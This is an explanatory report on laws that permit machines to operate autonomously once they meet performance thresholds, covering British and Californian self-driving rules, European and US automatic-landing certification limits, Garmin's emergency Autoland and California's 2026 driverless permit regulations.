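# Performance thresholds that make autonomous operation lawful

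## Laws that permit a machine to operate once it passes a performance test

Some laws forbid a machine to operate without human control until someone has shown that it performs well enough. The required level of performance is called a performance threshold. Such rules, or similar ones, apply to aircraft that land themselves, driverless taxis, diagnostic software and certain weapons. Once a machine has improved enough and is shown to meet the threshold, operating it without human control becomes legal, even though the text of the law has not changed.

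Where the law sets no performance test, as in New York, the legislature has to amend it each time it wants to allow a new machine. Drivers in New York must keep one hand on the wheel, and companies can seek exemptions for testing but cannot launch a commercial robotaxi service, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies such as Alphabet's Waymo apply to run pilot services outside New York City without a human operator in the vehicle. She dropped the plan a month later, as Bloomberg's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported. A technology lobbyist complained that such vehicles were already reducing accident rates in Arizona, California and Texas, but that record did not entitle any company to carry paying passengers in New York.

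In Great Britain, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* if it has a feature meant to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". This means driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State for Transport may then authorise the vehicle, but only after Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government was still consulting on that statement in June 2026.

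California has had the same type of condition since 2012, in section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, whose amended text appears in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). Except in tests with a driver ready to take over, an autonomous vehicle may not use public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the manufacturer's application. The DMV must approve it if the applicant has followed the regulations and completed the testing needed to satisfy the DMV that the vehicles are safe.

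Neither statute sets a numerical standard for how safely the vehicle must drive. Legislators left that to officials, so a law can include a performance threshold for years before anyone decides what performance it requires. In September 2025 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local planning agency, noted in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* that the DMV had still not adopted minimum safety performance standards. Companies named the conditions in which their vehicles could drive safely and vouched for the claim themselves.

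### Five questions

Anyone who writes such a law must choose what to measure, what level to require, what evidence to accept, who decides, and what ends the permission. Much of the vocabulary for comparing these choices comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-authors. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen US government agencies compared their experience with performance standards, rules that set an outcome and let the firm choose how to achieve it.

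A regulator can measure something close to the harm that worries the public or something further back in the chain of causes. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule about preventing injuries from aeroplane crashes with a rule that aircraft have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. The injury rule gives manufacturers wide discretion, while the engine rule gives them much less and protects passengers only to the extent that engine power prevents crashes.

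A measurement also applies only to the conditions of the test. A car that drives safely on a dry motorway may fail to do so in a snowy village. Manufacturers therefore declare an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. Under the British Act, the same vehicle can pass the self-driving test for one location and fail it for another.

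It matters, too, how much of the driving the machine does. The engineering body SAE International publishes a scale that many laws borrow:

- At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking.
- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed.
- At Level 2 it does both, while the driver supervises constantly.
- At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, drives within its operational design domain, but a person must take over on request.
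- At Level 4 the system needs no such person within that domain, because it can bring the vehicle to safety by itself.
- At Level 5 it can drive anywhere a human could.

California's statute covers Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. The levels describe how the person and the machine divide the work and don't measure how well the machine drives.

Regulators can base the required level of performance on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, or on what known technology can achieve. They can also write the requirement tightly or loosely. In the workshop's example, about vegetation beside railway track, a tight rule requires plants to be kept at least three feet from the rails, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A loose rule requires that the vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, which leaves more to the judgement of the railway and the inspector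 and gives neither much certainty. "Acceptably safe" is loose in this sense, which helps to explain why the British Act also requires principles for applying it.

**What evidence to accept.** A monitor in a smokestack records actual emissions. The risk of a rare catastrophe such as a reactor meltdown can't be measured this way, so engineers predict performance from simulations, which depend on assumptions. A model of a burning building, for instance, must assume how people react to a fire alarm. One participant in the workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models in their own favour. Driverless cars fall between smokestacks and reactors, since minor collisions are common enough to count but deaths are not. The experts who advised SFCTA distinguished proof of safety, which requires statistical rigour, from risk management, which limits the public's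 exposure to possible danger and which an authority can practise long before it has proof.

**Who decides.** The legal forms differ mainly in whose signature counts.

- *Type approval* is an authority's decision, before sale, that a vehicle design meets the rules. Great Britain uses it as a first stage, ahead of the separate authorisation for self-driving.
- *Self-certification* is the manufacturer's own declaration that a product meets the rules, with no approval before sale. This is the American system for vehicle safety standards.
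- An *exemption* releases a product from a particular rule. As the California DMV explained in draft regulations, nobody may sell a vehicle for use on US public roads unless the manufacturer has certified that it meets the federal standards or has obtained an exemption. A company might need one to leave out the steering wheel, and SFCTA observed that such exemptions do not regulate the software that drives the car.
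- A *permit* allows a particular company to carry on an activity, usually within stated limits. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment.

*Certification* is the most ambiguous of these terms. It is a formal statement that something meets a requirement, and its weight depends on who makes it. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft design after its own review, whereas section 38750 requires the manufacturer to make the certifications in its application. The laws also differ in how much discretion they give the decision-maker. The British minister "may" authorise a vehicle that passes the test, while the Californian department "shall" approve an application that satisfies it. The department can still add requirements for vehicles that can operate without a driver inside.

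A machine that passes a performance test may not keep performing at that level. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of fire-suppression equipment that looked adequate under a building's original conditions but no longer is, because the building's use has changed or its fabric has deteriorated. Software changes faster than buildings do. A law of this type therefore needs to let an authority suspend, narrow or withdraw permission on grounds such as a breach of conditions or a fall below the required level. It also needs to provide for in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of performance data after a system starts operating, or the authority will seldom learn that those grounds exist.

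### Kinds of condition

These laws set several main kinds of condition. One is a numerical performance limit that the machine must meet. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) proposed such limits for robotaxis. A company would move through five stages, from tests with a safety driver to full commercial service, and would advance only if its rates of collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews stayed within fixed limits over a fixed mileage. Another kind compares the machine with a human, as in the British aim that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A minimum-testing requirement, such as the test miles in California's driverless rules, sets an amount of testing but no pass mark for the results.

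The remaining kind is a required process. Its best-known product is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), Britain's Department for Transport described a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to produce a safety case and run a safety management system.

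Strictly speaking, only a numerical limit or a human benchmark is a performance threshold. A test-mileage requirement isn't one, because a company could complete the miles and drive them badly. Nor is a safety case requirement, because a company could write a careful safety case for a system whose rate of fatal crashes is still unknown. In practice, regulators combine performance thresholds with other kinds of requirements. For example, the US Federal Railroad Administration prescribes a crash-absorbing design for passenger train cars and also sets how much of an impact the cars must absorb in crash tests.

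*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in, and offers a theory of when each approach makes sense. Design-based rules, which the paper calls technology-based, prescribe equipment or steps to follow. Performance-based rules apply to outputs. Management-based rules apply to planning and require the firm to identify its own hazards, write procedures to control them and keep records for inspectors. The paper's leading example is food safety, where US meat and poultry plants must find the points in production at which contamination can be controlled, set a limit for each, and monitor it. Under this classification, a safety case is management-based, and a minimum-testing requirement is closest to a design-based rule because it prescribes a step rather than a result.

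A performance standard is workable if government can measure the output easily, and a design standard is workable if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules. Autonomous vehicles fit that description rather well because each company's system is different, updates alter it, and the outcome people care about most is rare. That would explain why regulators who set out to require safe driving so often end up requiring safety cases.

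A performance threshold for autonomous operation determines whether an activity may begin, whereas a textbook performance standard, such as an emissions limit, governs a factory that is already running. The closest equivalent in the literature on performance standards is the equivalency clause, which exempts a firm from a prescribed design if it can show comparable performance by other means. The requirement of a human driver can be read as the prescribed design, and the self-driving test as the way to qualify for an exemption. AI companies also use the term "capability threshold" for the reverse case, in which greater capability triggers more restriction.

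### Arguments for and against performance standards

The standard argument for performance rules is flexibility. Firms know more than regulators about how to reach a result, and a rule that fixes only the result lets them look for the cheapest way. Such a rule also adapts better to new technology. This may be the decisive point for autonomous machines, because nobody drafting California's statute in 2012 could have specified the design of a safe driverless car. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarised added that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" that hides how much safety it delivers, and that moving to a performance rule forces people to state what they want. The requirement that a human hold the wheel is open to the same criticism, because it settles who drives but leaves largely open how well they must drive.

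The main objection to these laws is that they depend on measuring performance. Coglianese argued in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that reliable information on performance can be difficult or impossible to get, and that firms can use their flexibility to evade the rules, as Volkswagen did with US emissions limits for seven years. Even an honest firm can satisfy the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose.

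A performance standard can omit important requirements even if it is measured perfectly. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults also struggled to open them, and many left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air-bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk. In both cases, the products met the standard, and regulators later had to add requirements. Similarly, a machine could pass a test for avoiding collisions and still block an ambulance.

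Small firms may prefer clear instructions to a performance standard, which leaves them the expense of working out how to comply. Loose standards also worry companies, which fear an inspector's discretion, and some inspectors, who are used to checklists. A design standard may be safer where the risk is high and an existing technology works well. That argument is weaker for a new kind of machine, which has no proven design to prescribe, but it does favour keeping the human driver until there is good evidence that the machine is safe.

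Little is known about how these considerations balance out in practice. The workshop's organisers searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other forms of regulation and found none. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural". He did not conclude that governments should give them up. In the longer article behind that essay, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he asked regulators to examine the alternatives just as closely, including how each would be enforced.

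How easily a performance test can be applied also depends on how narrow the machine's task is. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think it reasonable to give an AI-assisted braking system the same test as any other brakes. They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people use those models for so many different purposes.

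## Automatic landing: a one-in-a-million limit on bad touchdowns

An automatic landing system, or autoland, flies an aircraft down to a runway and lands it while the pilots supervise. On an airliner it usually follows an instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and a descent path of about three degrees. Just above the runway, the system raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. An aircraft approaching in a crosswind points partly into the wind, so the system must also align it with the runway before touchdown. Many systems then steer the aircraft along the centreline until it has slowed down.

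Airlines want such a system mainly because of fog. Pilots normally land by sight, and an instrument approach has a decision height at which they must either see enough to land or climb away (a "go-around"). In Category I, the most basic kind, the decision height is at least 60 m (200 ft). Category II allows heights down to 30 m, and Category III allows lower ones. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* describes the function as a way to land when visibility is too poor for a manual landing. The pilots can still disconnect the system, but a regulator who permits such a landing is relying on the machine's accuracy and wants proof of it beforehand.

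### British origins

During the Second World War, bombers returning to Britain sometimes found fog over every landing site. The government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) worked on the problem from the late 1940s. McManus's *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* credited BLEU with showing that a standard autopilot could land an aircraft if engineers added an automatic throttle and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

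Automatic landing was accurate early in its development. In *Blind Landing*, Charnley (1959), the unit's superintendent, reported that in tests in all weathers the system performed much better than pilots landing by hand in good visibility. He thought the remaining problem for civil aviation was safety and reliability. The system had a single channel, with no duplicate to take over after a fault, and Charnley was already considering how to monitor it.

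In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation told Parliament that the system had made more than 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). It was coming into use in the Royal Air Force's V bombers, and he was discussing a civil version for the Trident and VC10 airliners. But 10,000 landings were too few to settle how reliable the system was. Even if no landing had gone wrong, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a fleet of 100 airliners landing four times a day would make that many landings in 25 days.

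Manufacturers of civil aircraft had to satisfy the Air Registration Board. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, wrote that the requirements for blind landing still existed only as technical notes and working drafts because the Board was reluctant to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

Charnley's comparison with manual landing is now a formal requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires automatic landings to be at least as safe as manual ones. Manufacturers may not include landings that pilots make by hand when they calculate the risk, so a system used for one landing in a hundred must meet the same limit per automatic landing as a system used for every landing.

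### What counts as a bad touchdown

EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) contains the European rules for flying in poor visibility. One article, *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), sets limits on where and how an aircraft may touch down. Distances along the runway are measured from its threshold, the beginning of the part available for landing.

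| Event | Accepted probability, all variables varying as expected ("average") | Accepted probability, one variable at its worst ("limit") |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past the threshold | not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outboard wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
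| Load on the aircraft above its structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wingtip, engine casing or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The article requires only that breaches be "improbable". The probabilities come from the attached guidance, which EASA calls acceptable means of compliance, and they can vary where a particular aeroplane's characteristics justify it. Officials have still put a number on "improbable", which those in Britain and California had not yet done for "safely".

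In the average column, wind, weight, beam errors and the other variables all follow their expected distributions, so the probability describes landings in general. In the limit column, the manufacturer holds one variable at its most adverse value while the rest vary as usual. This second test can detect a dangerous condition that is too rare to raise the average much. Suppose an aircraft lands with its centre of gravity at the extreme of the permitted range once in a thousand landings, and one in 2,000 of those landings ends too far to the side. Those failures add only one bad touchdown in two million to the average, which may still pass. In the limit test, with the centre of gravity held at that extreme, the failure rate is 50 times what EASA accepts.

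If the adverse variable is wind, EASA adjusts the accepted probability according to how often winds of that strength occur. For long landings, it changes both the accepted probability and the distance limit. The limit in the average test is 823 m, where the touchdown zone lights end, and the worst-case test allows another 91 m.

A touchdown outside the limits is not necessarily an accident. The edge of a 45 m runway is 22.5 m from the centreline, so a wheel at 21 m is still 1.5 m inside the edge. EASA regulates the position of the touchdown instead of the crash rate. Engineers can measure that position on every landing, whereas a test programme would produce few crashes, if any.

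### A simulator, checked by about a hundred landings

Manufacturers show compliance through simulation and flight tests. The simulation has to cover flap settings, weight, centre of gravity, wind, turbulence, errors in the radio beams and tolerances in the aircraft's equipment. EASA provides models of the wind and the beams, so manufacturers have less room to choose favourable assumptions. Test crews then fly enough landings, typically 100, to check that the simulator correctly predicts how the aircraft behaves. Airbus says its engineers complete the full assessment in the simulator once flight tests have validated it.

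A hundred landings cannot by themselves demonstrate the one-in-a-million limit. If all 100 are good, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%, which is 30,000 times the permitted rate. A direct demonstration would take about three million landings without a failure, or 57 years of landing every ten minutes, day and night.

A hundred landings can show how widely the touchdowns scatter. If an aircraft's outboard wheels sit 5 m from its centre, a wheel reaches the 21 m line when the aircraft's centre is 16 m to one side of the runway centreline. If the sideways errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on that line, one landing in a million falls more than 4.89 standard deviations from it. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 16 ÷ 4.89, or about 3.3 m. A hundred landings are enough to measure it to within roughly 15%.

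That test is much easier to run, but its result is sensitive to error. If the true standard deviation is 15% larger than the permitted one, the aircraft will breach the limit more than 20 times as often as EASA accepts, so a manufacturer needs a measured standard deviation comfortably below 3.3 m.

The calculation can also go badly wrong if the errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. If one landing in a thousand met some disturbance, such as a distorted beam, that tripled the scatter, about a tenth of those landings would break the sideways limit. The overall rate would then be one in 10,000, a hundred times the permitted rate. Yet a programme of 100 landings would have a 90% chance of including none of these disturbed landings, and the disturbance would raise the overall standard deviation by less than 1%. The flights can confirm that the simulator is right about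 the conditions in which the crews flew, but engineers have to judge whether it includes every rare condition that matters.

EASA addresses this partly by requiring manufacturers to examine specific difficult conditions. These include a hilltop runway and one behind a 6 m sea wall, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below it, and uneven ground before the runway can make its readings misleading. Crews make individual landings at 5 knots below and 10 knots above the specified approach speed. They should also fly in the strongest steady wind that the simulation assumes. Because that wind may not occur during testing, EASA may accept as few as four landings in at least 80% of it, provided that the simulator's results match them and the system has margin left.

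EASA also gives less credit for simulation at higher airports, where thinner air changes how an aircraft lands. A manufacturer that wants approval for runways at 8,000 ft can test at 5,000 ft and simulate the rest. For approval at 10,000 ft it must test at 9,000 ft, and at 11,000 ft EASA gives no credit for simulation.

Monte Carlo simulation, the usual way to estimate a failure rate, runs landings under random conditions and counts the failures, so it needs an enormous number of runs to measure a rate of one in a million. *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System for a General Aviation* (Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel, 2016) instead used subset simulation for a light aircraft at the Technical University of Munich. This method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The program ran 500 random landings, picked out roughly the worst tenth, generated new landings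 resembling those, and repeated the process. Because each step keeps about one landing in ten, six steps reach a probability of about one in a million. A few thousand landings gave an estimate with a relative standard error of about 35%, for which plain Monte Carlo would need around eight million.

In simulations with a mean wind of at most 5 knots, a light breeze, the bank angle that the aircraft would exceed once in a million landings was 3.6 degrees, below the limit of 5. Mumm and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to study stronger winds, further sensor errors and uncertainty in the aircraft's aerodynamics. A one-in-a-million probability from a simulator holds only for the conditions simulated, so manufacturers must state limits such as the maximum wind in the aircraft's flight manual.

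### Equipment failures and the other approvals

The touchdown limits apply to equipment in working order, and separate provisions cover failures. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out both in *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. Its basic touchdown limits are nearly identical to those in EASA's average column, and the FAA accepts equivalent European criteria. The document is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the underlying regulations.

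Under that guidance, an undetected malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a safe go-around must be "extremely improbable", which aviation engineers equate with less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. After a fault, a fail-passive system may disconnect, but it must leave the aircraft balanced and close to its path so that the pilot can take over. A fail-operational system must be able to complete the landing after any single fault.

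The FAA tolerates go-arounds far more readily than bad touchdowns. In flight tests, only 95% of approaches that descend below 500 ft need to end in a successful landing, and the rest can end in go-arounds. The limit is stricter below 100 ft, where faults in a fail-passive system should force a go-around on fewer than about one approach in a thousand.

The FAA applies the same touchdown limits to systems that display guidance for a pilot to follow by hand. These landings also vary with the pilot, so the tests use pilots with different levels of experience. For a new installation, manufacturers typically need at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones.

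An aircraft that meets all these requirements is not yet authorized to land in fog. In the United States, its flight manual must state that the demonstration is not operational approval, which an airline must obtain separately. The crew must also be qualified and the runway suitably equipped. The FAA advises designers against cockpit displays that read "CAT III", because the aircraft may be capable of such a landing when the crew, operator or runway is not eligible for it.

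Permission can also lapse from one flight to the next. If a component fails on the way, the system should alert the crew, who may have to wait for better visibility or divert. Manufacturers must report failures and defects that could affect safety. Performance may also have to be shown again when equipment changes. If a replacement ILS receiver needs flight testing, the tests should include at least 15 landings. A manufacturer that cannot show the new receiver is equivalent to the old one should repeat the full programme.

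### Garmin's emergency system

Small aircraft have had automatic landing since 2020, but as an emergency system to save the passengers when the pilot can no longer fly. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Certified in Piper M600* (2020) reports that the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland in the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop, in May of that year. It was the first approval of its kind.

In the EASA article *Emergency Autoland*, Franklin (2021) explained that a passenger or pilot can start the system by pressing a button, and that it can also start by itself after signs of trouble such as an inactive pilot or low cabin pressure. It selects an airport by weighing runway length, fuel, terrain and weather, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It broadcasts its intentions by radio but cannot act on a controller's instructions. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* pointed out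 that after an engine failure the aircraft would probably come down away from an airport, and that at an airfield without a control tower it might hit other traffic.

Garmin won certification under a lower reliability standard than airliners must meet, The Air Current reported in January 2026. Category III systems need two or three sets of autopilots, altimeters and navigation equipment, and suitably equipped airports. Garmin considered the full requirements prohibitive for small aircraft. Its safety case assumed that the crew was already incapacitated, which Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, called "post-catastrophic". A system that failed in one such emergency out of a hundred would fall far below airline standards but still save nearly everyone.

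The FAA and EASA broadly accepted the argument, but neither Straub nor the FAA would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Garmin's threshold with the published limits for airliners. Testing began in 2014 and produced a first fully automatic landing in early 2016. Avionics News (2021) reported that by the time of certification, the testing had included thousands of flight hours and even more landings.

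Systems approved under the lower standard may be used in fewer situations. The flight manual supplement for one of the approved aircraft, the twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200, restricts the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits it in normal operations.

That restriction came into question the first time the system was used for real. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 belonging to Buffalo River Aviation landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the date and the successful landing. The FAA first said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

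The two pilots, who had no passengers, were conscious throughout. According to the operator's statement in The Air Current, the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 ft, and Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland on, although the aircraft was announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The operator cited a captain's authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

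Autoland landed the plane successfully, but the event weakens the assumption behind its certificate. With two capable pilots on board, the alternative was a landing by hand, which Garmin had not certified the system to match. The pilots also had little to help them supervise it. The manual supplement did not mention that the system cannot perform a go-around, and one pilot said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Straub conceded that Garmin was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating.

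One good landing provides almost no information about the failure rate and does not bring routine use much closer. In 2020 a Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for everyday automatic landings would be "much tougher" to certify. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight. It intends pilots to use the system routinely, so it is designing it to meet the existing autoland standards.

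### Landing with machine learning

Both kinds of autoland system have relied on software that engineers wrote to explicit requirements. A newer approach uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images, which would allow automatic landings at airports without radio beams. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explained why this approach did not fit the certification process of the time. For conventional software, engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. A neural network learns millions of parameters from example data, and nobody can match those parameters to individual requirements.

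Durand and colleagues proposed treating the network as a closed box and measuring how often it fails across its whole operational design domain. A separate team would keep a set of test images that the developers never see. The network would stop learning before it entered service, and conventional software would check its output. Because those checks would catch many errors, the network could be much less reliable than the complete landing system. In one example, they allowed it to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000.

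EASA was moving toward autonomy in stages. According to a 2023 account of its plans, it had published guidance for machine learning that assists a human crew and did not expect full autonomy until 2035 or later.

The existing touchdown limits could apply to such a system unchanged, because they concern where the wheels land, not how the aircraft finds the runway. The simulation would be harder to trust, because it would have to reproduce what a camera sees, including low sun, wet tarmac and snow over the runway markings. If its designers left out a rare visual condition, 100 test landings could miss the problem just as easily as they could miss a distorted beam.

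## California's driverless permits: required test miles and a safety case

Under regulations that California's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a company seeking a driverless permit must drive a required distance, explain in writing why its system is safe, and satisfy the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". California has set no limit on crashes by driverless cars comparable to EASA's limit on how often an automatic landing may go wrong.

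### Three stages

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of the state's vehicle regulations contains the testing rules, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 contains the deployment rules. Before the first stage of testing, a company must have tried its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads and concluded that they are safe to operate on those roads. In that stage, a trained driver sits at the wheel, supervises the system, and can take over immediately.

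The second stage, driverless testing, is open only to Level 4 or 5 systems. A company testing with a driver may use any public road in the state, but without one it must stay within a declared operational design domain. The public may ride during both testing stages, as long as the company receives no payment for the ride. The third stage, deployment, covers commercial service and sales to private owners.

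To move from one stage to the next, a company must complete a minimum number of "autonomous miles", meaning miles driven by the automated driving system.

| Vehicle | Miles with a driver, before driverless testing | Miles without a driver, before driverless deployment | Further miles to change the permitted operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (top speed 20–25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
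| Heavy goods vehicle (10,001 lb or more) | 500,000, of which up to 400,000 outside California | 500,000, of which up to 400,000 outside California | 250,000, of which up to 200,000 outside California |

A driverless taxi needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can enter commercial service. A driverless truck needs a million, including 200,000 in California, according to the law firm Covington. A Level 3 car, which needs a person ready to take over, skips the driverless testing stage and can qualify for deployment after 50,000 test miles.

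California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains these figures. The department based the 50,000 miles on the test records of companies that already held driverless testing permits. For trucks, it looked at how far fleets had driven in other states and set a higher figure because trucks travel farther and faster. Light vehicles must complete all their test miles in California because they will use complex city streets such as San Francisco's. Truck companies can count testing elsewhere if the roads and conditions are comparable.

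The light-vehicle requirement therefore reflects how much testing earlier applicants had done. The department did not calculate how many miles it would take to expose a dangerous system, and 50,000 miles is far too few to measure a death rate. It is also a small amount of testing for the industry. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, which means permit holders together drove 50,000 miles about every two days.

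Seven kinds of change require a new application and more test miles: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed, a different vehicle model, different days or hours of operation, and the removal of a restriction such as one on bad weather. A new version of the driving software is not on the list. A robotaxi company that wants to add Sunday service must drive another 25,000 miles, but it can replace much of its software without driving any. The regulations also don't require the original miles to come from the software version the company deploys. The DMV can immediately suspend a company that deploys autonomous functions it did not disclose, but an update can change how a disclosed function drives.

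### Permission to carry passengers

To run a robotaxi service, a company needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (PUC) as well as a DMV permit. The PUC regulates passenger carriers such as limousine and ride-hailing companies. It has separate programmes for free and paid rides, with and without a driver, and a company must hold the corresponding DMV permit first. For paid driverless rides, the company must also submit a passenger safety plan. Covington noted that the 2026 regulations left these requirements unchanged.

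In August 2023 the PUC voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that stalled robotaxis were obstructing fire crews. Under the DMV's rules, a company must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when it will start, but it does not need their consent.

### What the safety case must cover

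A company must describe its safety case in its application for each permit stage, including testing with a driver. It must show that safety engineering has ensured the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury".

The evidence has to address five areas. Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design cannot cope, as when a working camera fails to make out a pedestrian in low sun. The other three are artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The company must also supply information on 14 topics, or explain why one does not apply:

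- **The system and its use:** the intended service, the operational design domain, the system's design, its integration into the vehicle, and the testing process.
- **The people around it:** interaction between people and the machine, remote operations, encounters with first responders, and prevention of misuse.
- **The running of the fleet:** safety management, maintenance and cybersecurity.
- **What happens after a failure:** incident response and investigation, and the handling of crashes and crash data.

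The DMV took these topics from the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. For remote operations, for example, a company must report the average and maximum communication delay between the vehicle and its remote assistant, though the regulations set no limit on the delay. The company must also describe how it tested that the service can tolerate these delays.

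The April 2025 draft came closer to a performance threshold. It required the safety case to include "safety performance indicators", which would have given the department a measure for each of the company's claims, although the company would still have chosen the level to meet. The adopted definition omits these indicators and requires only a description of the evidence. The California DMV accepted in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the full evidence could be highly technical and voluminous. It added that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it would ask companies to explain which standards and methods they had used.

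### Data on how the vehicles drive

Every application to move to the next stage must also include data from road tests, including the miles driven, the collision reports sent to federal regulators over the past year, and instances of hard braking. Companies applying to test without a driver, or to deploy a Level 3 vehicle, must also report system failures. Those applying for driverless deployment must also report immobilised vehicles.

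The definitions determine how much these figures reveal:

- A *collision* counts if a company must report it under a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. California will keep the June 2025 reporting requirements even if NHTSA withdraws the order.
- A *hard-braking event* is a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. It counts only where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher, which excludes a typical 25 mph residential street.
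- A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. During testing, companies report it when the driver takes over in response.
- An *immobilisation* is a stop in a traffic lane by a driverless vehicle that cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. If a remote assistant gets the vehicle moving again with advice alone, the stop does not count.

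The hard-braking reports could be especially useful because they include what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object". Repeated braking for no recognized object might reveal a perception fault before it causes a crash. But companies file these reports only for testing. After deployment, the routine reports cover collisions, miles, immobilisations and, for Level 3 vehicles, system failures. Most of these are quarterly, while most testing reports are monthly.

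The department has therefore collected much of the information it would need to set performance thresholds. It could divide collisions or immobilisations by miles and require each rate to stay below a limit, as SFCTA had proposed, but it has not done so. A company can still apply after several collisions in its 50,000 test miles, and having none does not entitle it to a permit.

### How the department decides

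Covington pointed out that the regulations do not define the "unreasonable risk" a system must avoid. The department's language is similar to that of NHTSA, which investigates vehicle defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. Because the mileage is only an entry requirement, the outcome should depend on how the department judges the safety case and the test data.

It is less clear how closely the department will examine safety cases. In 2025 it wrote that it would evaluate the "completeness" of a safety case when a company applied, and consult the document again when investigating incidents. It said this approach preserved self-certification, in which a company must certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. If officials mainly check that all 14 topics are present, the company's own judgement will determine whether its vehicles count as safe enough.

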